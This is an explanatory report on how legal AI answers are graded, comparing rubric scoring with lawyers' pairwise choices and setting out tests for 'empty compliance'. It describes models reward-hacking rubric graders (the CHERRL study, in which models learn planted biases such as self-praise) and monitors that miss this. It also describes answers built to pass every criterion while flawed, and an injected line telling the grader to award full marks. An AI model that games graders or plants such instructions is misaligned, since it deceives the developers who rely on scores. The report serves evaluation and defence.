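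Some of $L$ may not be bias, since a longer memo may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than the length. Still, replacing rubrics with lawyers' preferences may not stop padding, because a model trained on those preferences would probably learn to write longer memos too.

Two other results support this less strongly. Surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices better than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4-mini's pairwise rankings were also closer to the attorneys' (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.38 for GPT-5.4). Some of that agreement could be because both the model and the attorneys ranked long, tidy documents higher.

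The more experienced attorneys also matched the intended order less often. The seven with at least 20 years of practice matched it in 55.7% of their pairwise choices, compared with 74.3% for the 14 with four to seven years. Perhaps senior lawyers care less about length, or value things the instructions did not vary, but seven people are too few to tell.

#### Objections and the case for pairwise choices

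Nagl objects that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ mostly in which issues they cover, and rubrics measure that well. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded work either, so other rubrics might have done better.

Yang and colleagues accept most of this. They did test versions that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and the gap between the methods stayed about the same, at 58% against 45%. But those versions were graded by GPT-5.4 instead of attorneys.

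The researchers give two reasons for using pairwise choices. People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one of them, and lawyers recognize some qualities, such as persuasive force, that they struggle to list. The study cannot show how much each factor contributed, and the researchers do not recommend giving up rubrics. They showed that 30 rubrics from a commercial benchmark missed most of a difference that attorneys could see, though the attorneys may have been responding largely to a difference in length.

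### The Polish appeal-board exam

A rubric can also fail when the difference in quality is very large. In a Polish exam, a model grader gave high marks to three judgments that the exam committee had failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on this exam, which is for membership of the National Appeal Chamber, the body that decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a judgment. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must make no cardinal error.

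The table breaks down the scores from the committee and from the model grader, GPT-4o, which used eight criteria the researchers drew from the committee's documents.

| Part of the grade | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
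| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

(The total also includes points for the structure of the judgment and the logic of its reasoning. Bielik is a small Polish model.)

For the two larger models, GPT-4o and the committee almost agreed about the language but disagreed about the law. The first criterion asked whether the judgment relied on provisions that existed, were necessary and applied to the case. The committee found misapplied provisions, irrelevant case law and articles that do not exist. GPT-4o gave all three texts 28 points out of 30, even though it had the correct analysis to compare them against.

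The committee members admitted that the judgments had at first looked convincing to them too. They changed their minds after reading closely, which GPT-4o apparently either did not do or did not do well enough.

GPT-4o ranked Bielik last, as the committee had, so its ranking was only partly wrong, but its pass or fail verdict was wrong every time. Its highest and lowest scores for the texts were also only five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

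The experiment had a small sample and only one model grader, which is now old. The criteria were broad, written to apply to any judgment in this exam, and a rubric that named the provisions this case required would have been harder to satisfy with the wrong ones. Karp and colleagues report only the committee's joint scores, so readers can't tell how closely its members agreed with one another.

### Studies in which a rubric helped

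Other researchers have found much closer agreement between lawyers and models that grade with task-specific guidance. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four final exams at leading US law schools, with and without the professor's rubric. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models German exam scripts to grade, sometimes with a marking scheme, a sample solution or both.

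*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked its graders one criterion at a time, with three attorneys and three models marking 341 criteria on model-written answers to US legal research questions. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, used a sample solution and ten general criteria instead of a separate rubric for each case.

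| Study | Grader compared with | Agreement with the grader | Agreement among humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cope and colleagues | The professor's grades | Correlation 0.78–0.93 with rubric, 0.66–0.80 without | Checked on one question only |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, public law, 16 scripts | The instructor's grades | Weighted kappa up to 0.91 with scheme and solution, 0.58 with neither | 0.91, instructor against assistants |
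| Al Zubaer and colleagues, criminal law, 71 scripts | Research assistants' grades | Weighted kappa up to 0.60 with both, 0.31 with neither | Not reported |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Majority of three attorneys | Kappa 0.71–0.73 | Kappa 0.64, attorney against attorney |
| Nagl and colleagues | Average of three blind reviewers | Correlation 0.76 | Reliability of one reviewer 0.63 |

The rows use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

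The comparison is fair within the first three rows, though, and there guidance improved agreement with the human grades. The best weighted kappa rose by 0.33 in German public law and by 0.29 in criminal law, where earlier models with neither a scheme nor a sample solution had shown almost no agreement.

These results are more consistent with JudgmentBench than they first appear. Students who sit the same exam differ a great deal in which issues they notice, and a professor's rubric can capture that because it is largely a list of issues. The three versions in JudgmentBench came from one capable model working from the same documents, so they probably covered many of the same issues and differed in how well they dealt with them, which a list of issues can't measure.

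#### How strong the agreement is

The 0.91 in German public law equals the human figure, but it is the best result from 27 models and comes from only 16 scripts on a single case about a ban on feeding pigeons. With so many models and so few scripts, the top result probably reflects luck as well as ability. Guidance also didn't help every model. According to Nagl, the same scheme and solution lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

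The lower figure in criminal law has several possible causes. Those scripts were take-home papers, about four times as long. A legal expert wrote the marking scheme for the study from the instructor's guidance, so its weights may differ from what the original graders had in mind. The assistants' grades may also have been unreliable, in which case no grader could have matched them closely.

The average of several human graders' scores is more reliable than one grader's score. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grade was 0.58, and the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. A model that agrees well with one professor has matched that professor's view, but another professor might have graded quite differently. In the US study of model grading, a professor regraded one question, and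 the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The models in *Legal Research Bench* were probably about as good at grading as one more attorney would have been. They matched the majority of three attorneys on 86% to 87% of criteria, while two attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4% on average. This comparison favors the models, because the majority of three attorneys is steadier than any single one. For three people marking yes or no, average agreement of 83.4% means that all three agreed on about 75% of criteria, and that each attorney matched the majority on about 92% on average. Comparing the models with that 92% favors the attorneys, because each attorney's own vote helps to form the majority.

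*BenGER* found that the grading model agreed less with the reviewers when the answers were written by models. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' on answers that people had written, alone or with AI help, and 0.64 on model-written answers. The researchers also tested whether the grading model came as close as the blind reviewers did to the grades given by the person who had set each case. It matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written answers and none of them on model-written ones. Only 15 of the 45 answers were model-written, so this is a weak result. Still, good agreement on student scripts may not carry over to benchmarks, which grade the work of models.

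### Why agreement is not validity

Suppose a partner and a model both use the original merger rubric to mark Memo A, which gets the merger question wrong, and both give it seven points out of ten. The client could still lose the contract despite this agreement, which shows only that the partner and the model apply the criteria in the same way. Whether those criteria measure good advice is a question of *validity*.

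*Legal Research Bench* tests the first of these much more than the second. A model there also has to decide whether an answer meets every criterion, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on 86.7% of the 45 answers. But the study derived that verdict from marks on single criteria and did not separately ask the attorneys whether they would have relied on the answer. The bankers in BankerVerifierBench also marked single criteria and were not asked this separately.

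That matters less if the criteria are complete. The attorneys who wrote the rubrics for Drozdov and colleagues were supposed to include everything a correct answer needs and nothing else, and the benchmark uses only questions with objective answers. Then applying the criteria correctly is close to grading correctly. The researchers say the benchmark leaves out strategy, negotiation and advice under uncertainty, where no complete list of criteria is available.

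Grades can also be wrong despite a high correlation with the correct ones. Nagl points out that a grader who gives every script three points too many has a correlation of 1 with the correct grades. On the German scale the pass mark is four points, so this grader would pass a script that deserved only one. Averages can be similarly misleading, because grades that are too high cancel out grades that are too low. In *BenGER*, the model's average grade was within a hundredth of a point of the reviewers' on a 100-point scale, but its grade for a typical answer differed from theirs by 10.8 points.

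Finally, people can agree for bad reasons. If all the attorneys on a panel prefer a memo because it is longer, a model that also favors length will score well on agreement, and readers won't be able to tell from the score that length was the reason.

### What each method suits

Pairwise choices work well for ranking, such as deciding which of two products a firm should buy or which model should top a leaderboard, but they are a poor way to decide whether work is good enough. A partner comparing the two merger memos would choose Memo B, which has the right answer but doesn't explain how to obtain the supplier's consent. The choice wouldn't show that gap, or that neither memo is ready to send.

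Grading with a rubric records what an answer is missing, so an associate can fix the omission, a candidate can contest the finding and a developer can see what kind of mistake a model keeps making. It also scores each answer independently of the others. Nagl considers a bare preference between two answers incompatible with the duty in German exam law to give reasons, and recommends pairwise grading more for leaderboards than for exams.

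Whether pairwise comparison saves time depends on the number of answers. In JudgmentBench, it was faster overall than rubric scoring because three answers make only three pairs. With ten answers, there are 45 pairs, and comparing them all would take about 86 minutes at the study's median times, against 47 minutes to score each answer once with a rubric. Graders can skip many of the pairs, but they then rely on a statistical model to infer the rest of the ranking.

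Thomson Reuters tests its legal assistant with both automated scoring and lawyers' judgement, according to Alexander (2026) in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*. Software scores every run, and experienced attorneys also review work for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use. Alexander argues for the attorney review because an answer that merely states a legal standard and one that applies it to the facts both pass a check for whether the standard appears.

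The attorneys thought Thomson Reuters' product gave a better answer than the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. The company sells the product, so the figure calls for some caution. If it is even roughly right, rubrics based on reference answers have a problem, because they include no points for whatever made the product's answers better.

Support for combining rubrics with pairwise comparison is mixed so far. Yang and colleagues suggest that attorneys use a rubric as a guide while comparing two pieces of work, instead of adding up points. But when GPT-5 used the professor's rubric to compare pairs of answers on the US law exams, it agreed with the professor no better than when it used the rubric to grade each answer alone.

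## Tests that reveal empty compliance

Developers cannot ask attorneys to read the work every time they change a model, a grader or a rubric, so between expert reviews they can use cheaper tests to look for empty compliance. Some tests use answers whose proper score the evaluator already knows. Others score the same answers in two ways to find disagreements.

### Answers with a known score

A *probe* is an answer that someone writes to test the grading. Nagl recommends deciding in advance how each probe may affect the score. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees a surprising score can usually find a reason to accept it.

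Some of the probes are fake answers. A blank page, an off-topic answer and a copy of the facts should score close to zero, while the model solution should score high. Other probes are altered versions of one real answer. Removing a decisive reason must lower the score, adding padding or an invented authority must not raise it, and a paraphrase with the same legal content must not change it.

The table applies these ideas to the invented merger rubric. The complete memo meets all five criteria and deserves its ten points. Memo B, which lacks the consent steps, the deadline and the disclaimer, gets six.

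| Probe | Proper score | Failing score | Likely cause of the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank page | 0 | Above 0 | The grader gives credit without evidence |
| The contract pasted in, with no advice | 0 | 4 | The rubric rewards quoting the clause and giving a deadline that the contract states |
| Complete memo, reworded | 10 | 8 | The grader relies on particular words |
| Complete memo, without the reasons why the merger triggers the clause | Below 10 | 10 | The rubric has no criterion for reasoning |
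| Memo B plus two pages on consent in general | 6 | 8 | The grader treats the topic as if it were the consent steps |
| Memo B plus a stock disclaimer | 6 | 7 | The rubric rewards any disclaimer |
| Memo B plus an invented court decision | Below 6 | 6 | No criterion covers invented cases |
| Memo B plus a line telling the grader to award full marks | 6 | 10 | The grader obeys text inside the answer |

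Four of these failures would happen even with a perfect grader: the pasted contract, the missing reasons, the disclaimer and the invented decision. For the invented decision, the table is stricter than Nagl, who requires only that the score not rise. The last failure is instructions hidden in an answer, which worked in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders in research that Nagl cites.

The padding test needs a starting memo that scores below full marks, because otherwise padding cannot raise the score. The evaluator should also grade the unaltered memo several times, because a model grader may score it differently on each run. If those scores vary by a point, a one-point change after padding is weak evidence that the padding had an effect. A lawyer has to check the altered versions, since a paraphrase that turns "must" into "should" changes the advice.

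Testing a defensible alternative requires a different contract, because the merger example has only one right answer. Suppose the contract only forbids the company from assigning it without consent. One memo follows the California decision and concludes that the merger is an assignment, while another follows the Delaware decision and concludes that it is not. If the memos are equally well reasoned, they should score about the same. Under a rubric based on the California memo, the Delaware memo would lose three points for its conclusion and three more for omitting consent steps and a deadline that it had no reason to include.

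To test how a grader handles follow-on errors, an evaluator changes an early conclusion in an answer and keeps the later steps consistent with it. The evaluator must decide beforehand how far the score may fall. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders of legal answers that used defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, although German exam law has rules on both.

### Answers that meet every criterion and still fail

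An evaluator can also have a model search for tricks that nobody has listed. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a bad answer that met every criterion in a rubric. A grader confirmed that the answer got full marks, and a separate quality check confirmed that it had a serious defect. The model then revised the rubric to catch the defect, and the process repeated for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed France in Asia, which the original rubric missed because it checked only the capital.

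The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt favored the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the full method raised this to 77.1%. When the model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them, the figure was 71.7%. On two of the nine test sets, revising the rubric from descriptions alone made it worse. So a developer who wants to test a legal rubric should have the model write a flawed memo instead of only listing possible weaknesses.

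In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) used a similar probe, but the model that reviewed each bad answer did not see the rubric. Adding criteria for the defects it found raised the rank correlation with scores from expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. They then prompted for a good answer that met every criterion, and the reviewer looked for anything still missing. That raised the correlation slightly further, to 0.395. The tests included law and finance questions from *PRBench*. But this correlation does not capture the benefit of finding a fault that the experts also overlooked, and adding a criterion for such a fault could even lower it.

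*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also generates answers designed to get a yes on every criterion, then has a model rate their overall quality. The attacks in *PReMISE* (2026) follow named strategies, such as using impressive formatting to hide thin content, citing fake authorities and mixing correct statements with subtle errors. *PReMISE* also rewords the criteria and has the grader score with the new versions. Rewording a clear criterion should make little difference to the scores.

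#### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

Clients sometimes ask for more certainty than the documents allow. A client might want the exact probability that a supplier will consent to a merger, even though nothing in the file supports a number. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-written rubrics reward an honest answer to such questions.

Each task included a small set of documents and a question that called for a conclusion they did not support. A model wrote a rubric from the documents and question, and an attacking model wrote an answer designed to exploit it. The attack succeeded if its answer scored at least as high as an honest one and broke a list of rules about what the evidence allowed. One question required a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, but the rubric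 gave full credit for "0.0%". The answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks. The benchmark also includes 48 questions that do have an answer, because otherwise a rubric that rewarded every refusal would look excellent.

### Locating the fault

When training or tuning raises a model's rubric score, three checks help to show whether its work has improved:

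- *Same rubric:* Strong graders from other model families mark the old and new answers with the original rubric.
- *Held-out criteria:* The graders mark both sets on criteria that played no part in training.
- *No rubric:* The graders compare the old and new answers as a whole. They should see each pair in both orders, as in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, because models can favor an answer for its position.

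| Same rubric | Held-out criteria | No rubric | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gain | Any result | Any result | The original grader was at fault |
| Gain | Loss | Old answers preferred | The rubric or its scoring rule is at fault |
| Gain | Gain | Old answers preferred | Both sets of criteria miss something, or the graders are biased |
| Gain | Loss | New answers preferred | The graders like the presentation, or the held-out criteria are too narrow |
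| Gain | Gain | New answers preferred | These checks found no fault |

A bad grader can hide a bad rubric. In the medical run with the weak grader, both were at fault. The developer should therefore repeat the other checks after replacing the grader.

The table also groups faults in the rubric with faults in its scoring rule. To separate them, an evaluator can recombine the existing marks without regrading. For example, grouping the merger memo's conclusion with the quoted clause puts Memo B ahead of Memo A. If no sensible grouping puts the better answer first, the rubric probably lacks a criterion.

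Held-out criteria are a better test if someone other than the rubric's author writes them. A lawyer who writes both sets of criteria in one afternoon will probably overlook the same faults in each. If scores on the held-out criteria differ from the judgments of the rubric-free graders, an expert has to read the answers.

### The self-internalization gap

Those checks need several strong graders, which are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure, the *self-internalization gap*, that needs only the rubric and the policy's own word probabilities.

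A model usually meets far more criteria when it can read them. According to the panel, the small Qwen model earned 75% of the available points on medical questions before training when the rubric was in its prompt, and 25% when it wasn't. Training is supposed to teach the model to write the higher-scoring answers without seeing the rubric, so the gap measures how much it still has to learn.

To compute it, the developer puts the rubric in the prompt and has the policy write several answers. For each answer, the developer then calculates how likely the policy was to write it with the rubric in view and how likely it would be without it. A language model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. The log-probability of an answer $o$ is the sum over its tokens, and dividing by their number $|o|$ gives an average:

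$$\ell_{\text{with}} = \frac{1}{|o|}\log \pi(o \mid x, C), \qquad \ell_{\text{without}} = \frac{1}{|o|}\log \pi(o \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is the question and $C$ is its rubric. The gap is the average difference over many answers:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely with the rubric. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2.

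The formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that KL penalties in training also use:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x, C) - \log \pi(o \mid x)\right] \geq 0$$

The divergence is zero only if the policy writes exactly the same way with and without the rubric. The gap is a per-token version of this divergence with the sign reversed, so it is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had read the rubric.

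#### When to stop training

Mahmoud and colleagues computed the gap from ten answers to each of 300 questions at regular points in training. Within each of their four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the turning points are better evidence. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training grader's score was still rising.

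A developer could therefore keep the version of the model from when the gap was closest to zero. Across three model sizes in medicine, the panel's reward for that version would have been at most 0.13% below its true peak. Choosing a version by the training grader's score would have left the panel's reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below the peak, so using the gap would have been a small improvement.

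The researchers also tested two other explanations for why the gap closed. The model's answers with the rubric in view stayed good throughout, so the gap did not close because the model got worse at using the rubric. Longer answers do not explain the pattern either, because answers lengthened most under the weak graders, where the gap stopped closing.

The main limitation is that the gap measures progress only against the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, even though rubric-free graders preferred the untrained model. It can show a developer that a model has stopped learning to follow the rubric, but not that the rubric is a bad guide. Measuring the gap also requires access to the policy's word probabilities, which a law firm that buys a finished product may not have.

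### CHERRL: planting a bias on purpose

It is hard to test a detector of reward hacking on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which the grader has a known bias. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

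where $b$ is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a three-part format. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the bonus rose without a matching rise in the ordinary score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each planted bias on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

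The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature reached set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The table compares these onsets with estimates from two detectors. The odds ratio measures how strongly each feature was associated with good answers early in training. A value above 1 means that good answers contained the feature more often than poor ones.

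| Planted bias | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detection agent | Step-by-step monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
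| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

Hacking generally began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training that rewarded those answers also made the feature more common. A legal model might likewise learn to exploit a bias towards disclaimers quite early, since careful memos often contain them. However, six runs are too few to establish the pattern.

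Neither detector had access to the separate parts of the reward. The monitor read three answers at each of 16 points in training and judged each point on its own. It missed all three medical runs, perhaps because a reassuring last line looks normal in a reply to a patient. Giving it the scores did not help. The detection agent compared early answers with late ones, hypothesized what had changed, and counted how often the suspected feature appeared. Its estimates of when the hacking occurred were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately with every model the researchers tried.

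Comparing answers over time would make sense for legal work too. One memo that ends "This memo addresses every issue raised" isn't a concern, but a reviewer should worry if 5% of memos ended that way last month and 90% do now.

CHERRL's biases are simpler than those of real graders, which tend to have several at once. The researchers planted one at a time, in one small model, and defined the onset dates themselves. All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm. The detection agent only reports hacking, so someone still has to repair the grader or the rubric.

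### Known tricks and shared blind spots

As Nagl points out, probes show only that known attacks fail. A grader that ignores the instruction "award full marks" may still be swayed by a memo's claim to be thorough. Having a model search for new tricks helps, but a model must also detect the defect. In *RubricArmor*, the same model wrote the bad answers, checked their quality and repaired the rubric in separate roles, so a legal error it missed could survive every round. Yang and colleagues also warn that mistakes in the quality check can end up in the revised rubric.

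Rubric-free graders can reward the same tricks as the grader used in training. When Wang and colleagues trained their model on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, it scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a model compares whole answers, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the comparing model favored some of the habits the bias had taught.

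Even the choice of model that checks for violations can change the result. Qin and colleagues kept 45 of one model's rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the set-up that decided whether each answer had broken the rules. The three set-ups gave measured failure rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The 15 failures found by the most lenient set-up were also flagged by the other two. But all three used the same written rules for each task, so a mistake in those rules could have affected all three results.

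## Writing and running rubrics that are harder to satisfy in form alone

Probes and held-out criteria can show that a rubric gives the wrong memo a higher score, but someone still has to write a better rubric. Several practices make rubrics harder to satisfy in form alone. Much of the evidence for these practices comes from outside law, and nearly all of them take expert time.

### Criteria for one task, and what they cost

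General criteria, which apply to any task of a certain kind, are the easiest to satisfy in form alone. In the Polish appeal-board exam, judgments that misapplied the law scored highly on a general criterion about the use of legal provisions. An instance-specific criterion can instead name the provision that decides the case. Nagl cites a grader that judged legal answers only on general correctness. Its scores correlated with those of legal experts at 0.02 to 0.08.

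*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) both had Chinese lawyers and doctoral students write criteria for individual questions, but organized the work differently.

| | Shi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 850 | 649 |
| Criteria | About 12,500 | 12,337 |
| Typical criterion | Several requirements, with partial credit | One requirement, met or unmet |
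| Review | A second expert reviewed each case blind, and professors audited 20% | Three experts worked on each question, then models tested the rubric |
| Reported effort | About three expert hours per question | About $177 in pay per question |

The three hours cover the question, the reference answer and the rubric, and add up to about 2,550 hours for the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues report paying about $154,000 to annotate 872 questions, which comes to $237 for each question kept in the final benchmark. American lawyers would cost much more. At $400 an hour, three hours per task would come to $1.5 million for a collection the size of Harvey's. Harvey's rubrics are also about four times as long as those of Shi and colleagues.

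Chen and colleagues also used models to look for weak rubrics. A small, a medium and a large model from the same family answered each question. If the rubric scores put the answers in the wrong order or barely separated them, an AI system proposed repairs and a legal expert approved or rejected them. The researchers dropped questions whose rubrics still failed. This method takes little effort and can find criteria that every answer meets, but it assumes that the largest model writes the best answer. The largest model may instead be the best at padding, so a rubric that rewards padding could pass.

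### What each criterion should require

A criterion such as "reaches the correct conclusion" rewards a lucky guess and fails a defensible alternative. For case analysis, Shi and colleagues therefore gave ten points to each step of the reasoning and five to each key fact or statute. In one example, a couple who had divorced on paper but still lived together were arguing over lottery winnings. A model grader gave an answer 76.5 points out of 80 without the rubric and 49 with it, because the answer had skipped part of the analysis and left out a relevant statute. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often a rubric makes such a difference. Checking reasons takes more judgement than checking a conclusion, which gives the grader more chances to be wrong.

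Each criterion should contain one requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders often gave credit for compound criteria that an answer had met only in part, which cannot happen when a criterion has only one part. Chen and colleagues made this a rule, but some of their published criteria break it. One requires the answer to cite Article 456 of China's Civil Code and to state that a repairer's lien on a car takes priority over a mortgage. The sample answer stated the priority without citing the article, so it earned nothing on that criterion, but it earned eight points under another criterion for stating the same priority.

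Splitting criteria can distort the weights. A topic that divides neatly into ten small facts may end up with more points than the client's main question, which has only one answer. A lawyer can avoid this by setting a points total for each legal issue, then dividing it among the criteria. Splitting also doesn't guarantee accurate grading. On 50 of Chen and colleagues' questions, the model grader agreed with legal experts on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59, which is lower than Drozdov and colleagues found on American legal research.

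#### Errors and needless content

Good penalty criteria name the specific mistakes a careless lawyer would make. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a man repeatedly sent money to a friend and later sued to recover it as a loan. The friend asks how to defend the case. An answer loses eight points for accepting without question that the money was a loan, and six for advising the friend to admit that it was in return for easier terms.

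Some rubrics deduct points for responses that meet a criterion only in form. In Shi and colleagues' consultation tasks, a model has to ask the client about missing facts, and it could try to earn points with vague questions. Each time it presses the client about honesty without pointing to a specific gap or contradiction, it loses three points, up to a maximum of six.

Penalties like these cover only the faults their author foresaw. In Ryu and colleagues' experiments, checking every sentence for truth and necessity handled other faults better than general criteria did, but this takes a lot of work on a long memo.

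#### Cardinal errors

A list of fatal errors, set before grading starts, stops good style from making up for dangerous advice. Shi and colleagues give a consultation zero if it suggests fabricating evidence, for example by backdating a contract. Failure clauses work similarly within one group of criteria.

The rule works only if the grader detects the error. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether a grader applying the rule would have caught the mistakes in the Polish judgments. A false alarm also reduces a good memo's score to zero, so an expert should confirm every zero in an evaluation.

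### When one step decides whether another arises

Suppose a rubric gives four points to question A and six to question B, and the answer to A decides whether B arises. A contract that only forbids assignment without consent can raise both questions, because American courts disagree about whether a merger counts as an assignment. Question A is whether this merger counts as one, and question B is how and by when the company should obtain consent. Suppose also that three memos give equally good arguments on A.

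| Memo | Answer to A | Points for A | Points for B | Score out of ten | Score out of the points that arose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Second | Yes | 4 | 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Third | No | 4 | Does not arise | 40% | 100% |

If the third memo is scored out of ten, it gets 30 percentage points less than the second, although it left out nothing that its own conclusion required. That conflicts with the answer latitude that German law gives candidates. Scoring it out of four instead is unfair to the other two memos. The third memo then ties with the first, whose author also worked out a complete consent process, and beats the second, which argued A just as well and did half of B.

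Rescaling also creates a bad incentive in training. A model that argues A well but usually earns half the points on B would score 70% by answering yes and 100% by answering no. It would learn to answer no even when the client needs to prepare for the opposite result.

Nagl's solution is to give each defensible answer its own scoring path, weighted so that equally good answers earn equal scores regardless of length. A memo that answers "no" might earn its other six points by explaining how likely a court is to disagree, what the client would lose in that case, and whether to ask for consent anyway. If the "no" path involves less work, a lawyer has to decide how many points a complete answer deserves, because no formula can determine that. The lawyer might choose eight out of ten, and would then have to apply that decision to every memo.

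The grader also has to record why a memo lacks B:

| Why B is missing | What the grader does |
| --- | --- |
| The memo defensibly answered no | Uses the other path |
| The memo wrongly answered no | Treats the omission as a follow-on error, whose weight the expert decides |
| The memo answered yes and forgot B | Marks the criteria for B as unmet |
| The task asked for B as a fallback in any case | Marks the criteria for B as unmet |

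If a memo argues both ways, the grader must not pick the path that scores better. Otherwise, a memo could collect points by hedging.

This problem comes up in real rubrics. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, a person made images of a chair with an AI image generator and accused others of copying them in a product. Step 1 is whether copyright protects the images, and step 2 is whether the product infringes it. The researchers say that step 2 becomes moot if the images are not protected, and that they grade the reasoning independently of the conclusion. But their criteria for step 1 include stating that the images are a human's intellectual achievement. An answer that defensibly argued the opposite would lose points there and have no reason to discuss step 2, which is worth another ten points.

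Their rubric also gives no credit for reasoning in the wrong order. A model can't earn credit for discussing infringement before establishing whether there is anything to infringe, but a sound answer could also lose credit for its layout. Some leading models scored roughly 6% to 8% lower for reasoning on questions with a required order, and part of that gap could be due to presentation.

### Choosing among model-written criteria

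Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a model draft the criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured how many of a lawyer's criteria a model could recover from the instructions and documents alone. The researchers used 20 document-review tasks from Harvey's benchmark, mostly due diligence. They developed their method on 16 and tested it on the other four.

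GPT-5.6 Sol proposed criteria by reading freely, working through the contracts clause by clause, following names across documents, and checking whether the analysis should mention each stated fact. A final step restored missing figures and clause references to the drafts. Following details across documents can uncover problems that a quick reading would miss. For example, if the main text mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million and a schedule lists six worth $1.775 million, a good criterion requires the memo to point out the discrepancy.

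Lawyers wrote 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. The model generated 336 to 478 per task, which covered 87.6% of the lawyers' criteria on average. Adding a new way of searching for criteria raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the existing ways raised it by at most 1.5. A developer should therefore ask for criteria from different angles instead of repeating one prompt.

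However, a rubric with 400 criteria is too long, and choosing a shorter list proved difficult. The table compares an automatic ranking with a selection guided by the lawyers' rubric. The guided selection would be impossible in practice, but it shows how many good criteria the pool contained.

| Criteria kept | Coverage, automatic ranking | Coverage, guided selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
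| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 criteria, the rubrics missed about 12% of the lawyers' requirements because the model never proposed them. The model did propose another 53%, but the ranking left them out. Most of the omissions therefore came from choosing criteria rather than generating them.

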